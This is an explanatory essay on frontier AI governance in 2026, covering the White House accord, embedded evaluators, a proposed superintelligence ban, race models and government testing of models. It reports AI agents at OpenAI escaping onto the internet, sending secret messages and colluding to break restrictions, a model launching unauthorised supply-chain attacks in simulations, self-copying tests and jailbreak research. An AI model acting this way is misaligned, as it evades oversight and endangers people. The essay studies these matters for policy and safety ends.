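"It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump told reporters in September 2026. "They're very complex." A company's own researchers know how they trained a model and what went wrong. They can test it during training, when a fault may be easier to fix, while outsiders often see only the finished model. Companies also have far more computing power than even the expanded American centre that the Federation of American Scientists proposed would have.

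The existing centre is poorly equipped to take over the job. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which worries critics who want the centre to be independent of politics.

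These are good reasons for companies to do most of the safety research, but it doesn't follow that they should also decide whether the results are good enough. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues that "no single company should have the discretion" to release systems that undermine national security or severely disrupt the economy. It points out that governments oversee aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where companies also know their own products best. CAISI's weakness is also partly a choice, since Congress could give it more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to do so.

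### The White House accord

The administration's preferred arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord has four layers of controls but originally had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed to deadlines after meeting Trump's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

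| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
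| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This design is sensible in principle. If the people running the controls miss something, the internal team may catch it, and the auditor can report to directors who don't depend on either group. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

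The most obvious objection is that companies face no penalty for breaking their promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. He suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but by early November the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents.

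Supporters can reply that a public promise with a date is easier to check than a vague commitment to safety. By January 2027, reporters and investors will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. The government could also still turn the accord's steps into law later. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, while David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, treated it more as an achievement and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

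The dates are useful, but they mostly show whether a company has set up the right committees. A company could meet them all before its auditor had found anything. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as intended. Some companies were already doing part of what they promised, which makes it harder to tell how much difference the accord has made.

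### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories have gone further and let outsiders in. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic gives the six-person team equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

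| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | METR; SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like for METR, less for the others | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Who may publish | METR, without a company veto; the others have more limited rights | Each organisation independently |
| What the company may hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

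Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. An outsider can read the private material and tell everyone else whether the company's conclusions are reasonable. Such a review also weakens Trump's claim that models are too complex for outsiders to examine. If six people from a nonprofit can do it with the company's help, government experts presumably could too.

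METR's work has already shown why the access matters. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but it was more reassuring than the evidence supported. Readers wouldn't have known this without METR, and they still couldn't fully check its reasoning because much of the evidence was redacted.

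An earlier review better shows how this can work in the open. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from automating AI research. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers could see how the assessment had changed.

Some critics think even this is too cosy. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no power that Anthropic couldn't take away.

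To protect independence, Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it for money. That addresses financial conflicts but not friendships. METR's willingness to correct the company in public is better evidence of independence, though there are only a few cases. The complaint that evaluators lack power is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors represent a government that can give the bank orders. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic decides what to do about it.

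OpenAI's assessors have a similar problem with scope. An assessor that has agreed to examine one set of risks may do it well and still miss a danger elsewhere in the company. A request to delay publication could also matter, since a warning is much less useful after a model's release. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a second assessor check the first one's work, but only if the company gave the second assessor access.

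Even so, METR's right to publish goes beyond the accord, which has the external auditor report to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four layers requires that report to be shown to the public or the government.

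## The case for limiting the race itself

People who want to limit the race think safety research will keep falling behind while developers are free to build the next model as soon as they can. Researchers need months to understand a new system and fix its faults, and by then there is often a more capable one with faults of its own. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its own research. At that speed, models make what used to be a year's progress in the six months it can take to design a test. AI can also speed up safety research, but only if companies choose to use it for that.

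Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, are the best-known American politicians to take this view. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, quotes him as saying that "it is irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward". Casar said that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Their main example is an incident at OpenAI that the company took nearly two weeks to notice. More than 1,000 AI agents found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions.

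That incident is good evidence that a leading company couldn't supervise its own systems. It's weaker evidence that research could never catch up, since better monitoring might have found the messages within an hour. But Sanders only needs to argue that companies shouldn't build more powerful models until they can control the ones they have.

Some people inside the industry agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

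### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar published their bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause would last until the department was running and had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

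*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, is weakest in its definitions. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people use the word for something far beyond human ability, and a system that only matches people might be quite close to today's models. The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, help design weapons of mass destruction or automate AI research. Reason points out that the sponsors say current models can automate research, so the bill would seem to outlaw models already in use. Casar says, correctly, that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, but it could cover every frontier model.

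A ban of this kind would also need a lot of testing. Someone would have to decide whether a model gives a weapons designer enough uplift to fall under the ban, and CAISSI's draft guide to measuring uplift addresses this sort of question. The third view therefore still relies on public assessment, and would give the assessors' results legal force.

The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it.

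Others want a pause with conditions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary "until such time as we have much better ideas about regulation and alignment" (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). But he opposes a permanent ban by one country (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked AI companies to pause for at least six months and governments to step in if they didn't. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar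 terms.

Simple game theory explains how the people running the AI race could be sincere when they say they would like to slow it down, and still keep racing.

### A model of teams racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. A team can go faster by skipping precautions. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on the precautions it took.

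| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with skipping precautions |
| s | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

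In an example with µ and e both equal to 1, two teams start at a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.009. The cut also makes its AI slightly more dangerous, but this matters only in the half of cases where it wins, so it lowers the team's expected payoff by about 0.005. The team therefore benefits overall from the cut, and the other team has the same reason to make one.

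Teams stop benefiting from further safety cuts at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The general formula for this safety level is s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, the chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had been careful.

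The paper doesn't consider a team that refuses to join in, but its assumptions are enough to work out what would happen.

| What the two teams do | Expected value to each | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both take full precautions | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0% |
| One takes full precautions, the other replies as best it can (s = 0.82) | 0.33 and 0.54 | 12% |
| Both race | 0.25 and 0.25 | 50% |

A team that sticks to full precautions does better than it would in the race, even though its rival takes advantage of it. But once the rival has settled at 0.82, the careful team would do better still by cutting its own precautions. The rival would then cut further, and both would slide back to 0.5. So the careful team benefits only if it can't change its mind. This is the best theoretical argument for a legal limit, because a law can hold a company to a choice it would like to make but couldn't stick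 to alone.

### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With full information, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. If two bitter enemies are 0.3 apart in capability, the weaker one would give up all its precautions to win, so the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.3 and stay ahead. The average gap between two teams is a third, so the chance of disaster averages 67%. The following results come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas.

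| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity between teams always increases the risk. Adding teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

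Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger. "We'd be better off not knowing," Armstrong and colleagues wrote. That would be a problem for public testing institutes, because every developer can see from a published evaluation how it compares with its rivals. But the result may not hold in general. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes later work in which revealing capabilities lowered the risk in most races, except when the rivalry was very intense and a team could almost guarantee victory by cutting corners on safety. The two-team case with lower enmity partly supports this, because teams there are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

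### When safety research makes developers go faster

One way public safety research could change the race is by making precautions quicker to take. In the Armstrong model, halving the time precautions take has the same effect as doubling µ, which cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 33% for two bitter rivals who know their own capabilities. An example of such research would be developing a cheap, fast test that every developer can run.

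It could also make skipped precautions less dangerous, for example by finding a way to contain some accidents after they begin. Suppose researchers make every skipped precaution a fifth less dangerous, so that a team with no precautions has an 80% chance of disaster instead of 100%. The first pair of teams, who knew nothing about anyone's capability, had settled at a safety level of 0.5. Skipping precautions now adds less risk and winning is worth more, so they cut their safety to 0.25. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60%, whereas it would have fallen to 40% if they had stayed at 0.5.

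Even a discovery that halved the danger would not make the world safer in this example, because both teams would drop all their precautions and the risk would return to 50%. Only a larger improvement would leave the world safer than before the research. These numbers come from an extension of a very simple model and are not a forecast. They show that a real scientific success could help much less than it seems to, or even do harm, if developers use the gain to move faster.

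Researchers have taken this possibility seriously for some years. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, lets people explore whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer AI systems. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that "technical AI safety research alone may not be enough to achieve AI safety". The essay *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* raises a different concern, that careful companies may adopt a costly safety method and turn down profitable contracts, while reckless ones ignore it and attract the investment. If so, publishing the method would give an advantage to the developers least likely to use it.

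Jones's estimates of how much to spend on safety depend on how much that spending reduces the risk. If developers offset its effect, the spending would reduce the risk by less or, in the worst case, increase it. In that worst case, the best amount to spend would be zero.

### When a subsidy helps

Jensen and colleagues studied a more realistic kind of help. In their model, a government or a cloud company makes computing power cheaper for developers. Unlike a grant that must be spent on safety, this computing power can also be used for performance, and most of the paper's warnings follow from that.

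Whether cheaper computing power makes identical developers safer depends on three numbers: how well safety improves as a developer spends more computing power on it (α), how well performance improves as a developer spends more computing power on that (β), and how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises (θ). Cheaper computing power improves safety if θ is less than α/β. If θ is greater, developers create danger faster than they can remove it, and making computing power more expensive would improve safety.

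In one of the paper's examples, α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is at θ = 1. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster and then doubles its computing power for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 91%. If θ is 2, it falls to about 86%, even though the developer uses twice as much computing power for safety.

Giving only one developer a discount on computing power can work very well, but the discount has to be enormous. A large enough discount puts that developer so far ahead that nobody can compete, and it can then use its cheap computing power for safety. A small discount may just make it race harder or push its rivals to cut corners. When better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, it's better to help the more productive developer than the one behind, because helping the one behind makes the race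 closer. If the tradeoff between performance and safety is very steep, it's safest not to give any developer a moderate discount.

Jensen and colleagues found that helping the most careful developer is often unsafe. If one developer thinks safety is far harder than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more worried one is better. But if their views differ only a little, the help can reduce safety because the rival responds by taking more risks. These results are patterns found by solving many versions of the model on a computer, and they have not been proved mathematically.

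Governments should therefore be careful about giving AI companies general support in the name of safety. A company given free chips for a "safety and innovation" programme could easily use them only for innovation. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets cheaper computing power only if it commits to a certain level of safety. A public institute such as AISI avoids part of the problem by doing the research itself, but it can't stop a developer from using a new safety method as a reason to release a more powerful model sooner.

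### One winner, costly safety and a single race

These models assume that the first team to finish takes everything. That hasn't been true of AI so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all built large businesses by selling similar products, and a company that is three months late can still make a lot of money. If second place is worth having, a developer has less reason to take risks. But the assumption might hold for the last stage of the race, if AI that improves itself gives its owner a lead that nobody can close. Everyone who cites these models in favour of a ban is relying partly on that possibility.

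Having several winners isn't necessarily safer either. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, while in Jensen's basic version every developer can. If five developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding a disaster, the chance that all five avoid it is about 77%.

Making AI safer also doesn't always slow its development. A contributor to *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the Armstrong paper, suggested that developers would have to make their systems safe in some respects just to make them useful. Few people would use an AI assistant that deleted the wrong files, for example. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a low or negative θ, and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they kept crashing. When customers demand safety, developers have a commercial reason to take precautions and the race does little harm,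 but they have no such reason to take precautions that customers don't notice.

The most pessimistic assumption may be that the teams race only once. Real developers release a new model every few months and can see some of what their rivals do. Suppose the two teams in the first example race repeatedly and agree to take full precautions. A team that breaks the agreement raises its expected value from 0.50 to 0.54 in that race. If its rival then stops cooperating, it gets 0.25 instead of 0.50 in each later race. Even a fairly impatient company would keep to that agreement. The agreement fails if cheating is hard to detect. It also fails if one race could be the last, because a team that expects to win permanently has no reason to worry about how its rival responds.

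This algebra suggests that the case for limits depends heavily on how decisive winning the race will be. We would need evidence to know how real companies behave.

### Checking a pause, and the country that pauses alone

An agreement to stop only works if each side can tell whether the other has stopped. Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control and argues that if Ronald Reagan could make a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, Trump can make one with Xi Jinping. A large data centre is hard to hide, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors could not simply count buildings as they counted missiles. They would need to see what the chips were doing, and both governments would worry about spying.

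Developers also find ways to train models with less computing power, so a limit based on the number of chips would need regular tightening. Supporters of a pause can reply that inspection only has to catch a large violation before the violator gains a decisive lead, and that a rule covering only the biggest training runs gives inspectors far fewer places to look. That seems reasonable for a pause of a year or two, but much less convincing for the permanent worldwide ban that Sanders and Casar want.

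The other objection is that a country that pauses alone would give its rivals the lead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. In the two-team version of the Armstrong model, dropping out removes the danger, because the remaining team has nobody to beat and takes full precautions. But if enmity is 1, the team that dropped out sees its rival's success as no better than a disaster. The objection therefore depends on enmity, or how bad it would be for China to get there first.

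Leaving the race achieves less when there are more competitors. If five bitter rivals know nothing about anyone's capability and one drops out, the chance of disaster falls only from 80% to 75%. A ban that stopped every American company would remove several competitors at once, but those left might be less careful than the ones that stopped.

The sponsors have partly planned for this. Their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. But the domestic pause would take effect whether or not those efforts succeeded, so Marcus and the company leaders who favour a joint slowdown can't support the bill as written. Sanders might answer that if every country waits for the others, nobody will pause. An American pause with a fixed end date would be one way to test whether China would reciprocate, and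 it would give up much less of the American lead than a permanent ban.

Some pressure for joint limits comes from outside Congress. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports a British call for a ban on superintelligence, which one supporter described as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, has asked for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspectors who had already learned to check safety standards would be much better prepared to check compliance with a pause.

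## How government institutes test AI models and what they have found

Government institutes test what AI models can do and how well their safeguards work. They mainly use five kinds of test: question sets, long tasks for AI agents, simulated cyber-attacks, trials with human volunteers, and attempts by experts to defeat the safeguards. The best public collection of results is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 models.

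### Question sets

A question set works like an exam. AISI wrote two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions covering topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or similar experience answered the same questions and averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Other AI models often mark the answers, which is fast, but their mistakes affect the scores.

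Exams are easy to repeat, so an institute can give the same one to every new model and track progress. But they mostly measure knowledge, and a model that can explain an experiment may be little help to someone with a contaminated sample in a laboratory. A developer may also have trained its model on questions that were already online, which is a good reason to keep them private.

According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST distinguishes between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on similar questions in general. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right has an accuracy of exactly 80% on that set. But if the questions are a random sample of all those the testers could have asked, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The model's accuracy on such questions in general is therefore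 probably between 72% and 88%, and a rival that scored 84% may be no better. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### Long tasks and the time horizon

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running code or searching the web. Testers give an agent a goal, such as repairing a faulty program, and check whether the result works. Unlike an exam, this shows whether the agent can follow a plan and recover from mistakes. Automatic marking needs a clear right answer, so these tests don't show how the agent would cope with vague instructions or a customer who keeps changing the order.

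AISI summarises some of these results as a time horizon, using a method from METR. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, and AISI then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Here are invented results for a model that tried nine tasks of each length.

| Time a person needs | Tasks solved, out of 9 | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
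| 7.5 minutes | 8 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 3 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 1 | 11% | 1 to 8 |

Each time the tasks get four times longer, the odds fall to a quarter of what they were. A standard curve for this kind of data is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The invented results fit the curve perfectly with k = 1 and h = 60 minutes, so this model has a time horizon of an hour, although none of its tasks would take a person an hour.

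The model can't yet do an hour's work reliably. Its chance of success reaches 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of 36 seconds or less. The horizon estimate is also imprecise because it is based on just 36 tasks. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the results, runs from about 27 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes.

The growth rate of the horizon is more dependable than its length. If the experts overestimated the length of every task by half, the horizon would be too long by half, but its doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if they misjudged long tasks by a different proportion than short ones, which is quite possible because few people have timed themselves on a hacking task that takes 20 hours.

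### Simulated cyber-attacks

In a cyber range, an agent attacks a simulated network of computers. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network of about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers count the steps the agent completes, so they can measure its progress even when it doesn't finish the attack.

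A range tests whether an agent can combine skills it has shown separately. An agent that succeeded at each of 32 steps 95% of the time, and couldn't retry, would finish the whole attack only 19% of the time. But AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Success therefore suggests that a model could attack a small, poorly protected network, but is little evidence of whether it could attack a well-defended one, such as a bank's. When an agent gets stuck, AISI also can't always tell whether the agent lacked hacking skill or couldn't carry out a long plan.

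### Trials of uplift

None of these tests measures how much a model helps a person. To measure that, researchers divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use a model, while the other has only the internet. Because the groups are chosen at random, a large difference in their results is probably due to the model rather than to one group having more skilled people.

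Imagine a trial with 100 people in each group, where 40 succeed with the model and 20 succeed without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.063

or 6.3 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 32 points. With the same success rates but only 25 people in each group, the interval would run from −5 to 45 points, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the model made no difference.

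Researchers often report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success in this trial are 40 to 60 with the model and 20 to 80 without it, so the odds ratio is 2.7, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 5.0. Only twice as many people succeeded with the model, so the odds ratio does not mean that the model made success 2.7 times as likely.

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for people with a frontier model as for those with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is strong evidence that the models helped, but the practical effect depends on how many people can do the task without one. An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a success rate of 1% to about 4.5%, and a rate of 10% to 34%.

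Writing a plan is also easier than carrying it out. AISI checked some AI-written plans in a laboratory. In its internal studies, novices with a model completed hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though this may be partly because persistent people ask more questions and do better work.

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, and a newer model has often come out by the time the results are ready. The trials are also hard to compare if one team recruits complete beginners and another recruits biology students. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced CAISSI's draft guide on 24 November. If other testers adopt the guide, they could at least combine several small trials into a more precise estimate.

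### Attempts to defeat safeguards

A jailbreak is a successful attempt to get past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. The time experts need to find one is a rough measure of how strong the safeguards are.

A jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one is much less conclusive, because another team might succeed with more time or a better idea. A jailbreak alone also doesn't show how much harm someone could do with it, because the model may answer a forbidden question wrongly or in a way that a beginner couldn't use.

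### What AISI had found by the end of 2025

| Test | Earlier result | Latest result in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone with 1–3 years' experience | Under 9% solved in late 2023 | 50% solved |
| Length of hacking task that a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour in mid-2025 |
| Biology questions | 40% below experts in 2022 | 60% above experts |
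| Advice on laboratory problems | First model beat experts in mid-2024 | Almost 90% above experts |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved in late 2023 | Over 40% solved |
| Simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself | Under 5% solved in early 2023 | Over 60% solved |
| Time for an expert to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

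The comparisons with experts sound more dramatic than they are, because experts got only 38% of the biology questions right. A model that did 60% better still got only about 61% right.

AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, meaning one that usually needs ten years' experience. Models were much worse at carrying out a series of steps. In one cyber range, AISI tested them on the first three of nine stages, and they were getting better at the easiest stage but rarely completed the other two.

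In tests of self-copying, models did fairly well at tasks such as getting money and renting computing power, but struggled with later steps, such as keeping a copy running on someone else's machine. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The time needed to find one rose from ten minutes to seven hours, which is encouraging, but that comparison comes from two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, and simple, widely known attacks still worked on some recent models. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science exam explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI thinks resistance depends most on how much effort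 a company puts into its defences.

AISI didn't name the models or companies in these comparisons, so readers can't use them to choose the safer product or to criticise the company with the ten-minute safeguards. The report is therefore much better evidence about the industry as a whole than about any one developer. It also includes surveys on AI in politics and AI as emotional support.

### Faster progress in 2026

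The hacking results soon went out of date. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of task models could complete was doubling every few months, that this pace had increased, and that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trends. A one-hour limit on task length would grow to 2.8 hours in a year if it doubled every eight months, and to eight hours if it doubled every four months, a pace chosen only for illustration.

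Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks from start to finish. In the results published four months earlier, models had rarely managed the second stage of a range.

The measured pace of progress also depends on how much computing power testers allow. They usually limit tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so an agent can run out partway through a task it could have finished. When AISI raised these limits in 2026, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve changed, as did how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. If newer models make better use of extra tokens, tests with a fixed limit will understate how much they have improved.

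In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. The seven hours of expert work measured in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to what a well-equipped attacker needs now. In October, AISI tested open-weight protein models, whose weights anyone can download. Removing dangerous data before training worked well as a safeguard, although further training might undo it.

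AISI has also tested whether agents carry out attacks without being told to. In September 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack targets software or services that other people rely on. This finding is worrying in a different way from a high hacking score, because it concerns what a model tends to do, not just what it could do for a criminal.

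### Chinese open-weight models

An open-weight model is cheap to run and useful to researchers, but its developer can't monitor how people use their copies, fix weaknesses in them or recall them. CAISSI assessed three Chinese open-weight models in 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, then GLM-5.2 in July and GLM-5.3 in September, both from the Beijing company Z.ai. These percentage scores are from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which the centre published under its earlier name, CAISI.

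| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning software flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | No result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
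| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The science questions are now too easy to separate these models. The private programming test is more informative, though it doesn't separate GLM-5.2 from DeepSeek V4 Pro once the margins of error are included. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. Developers may have trained on material resembling the public tests, or the private test may be harder.

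To combine different tests into one score, CAISSI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

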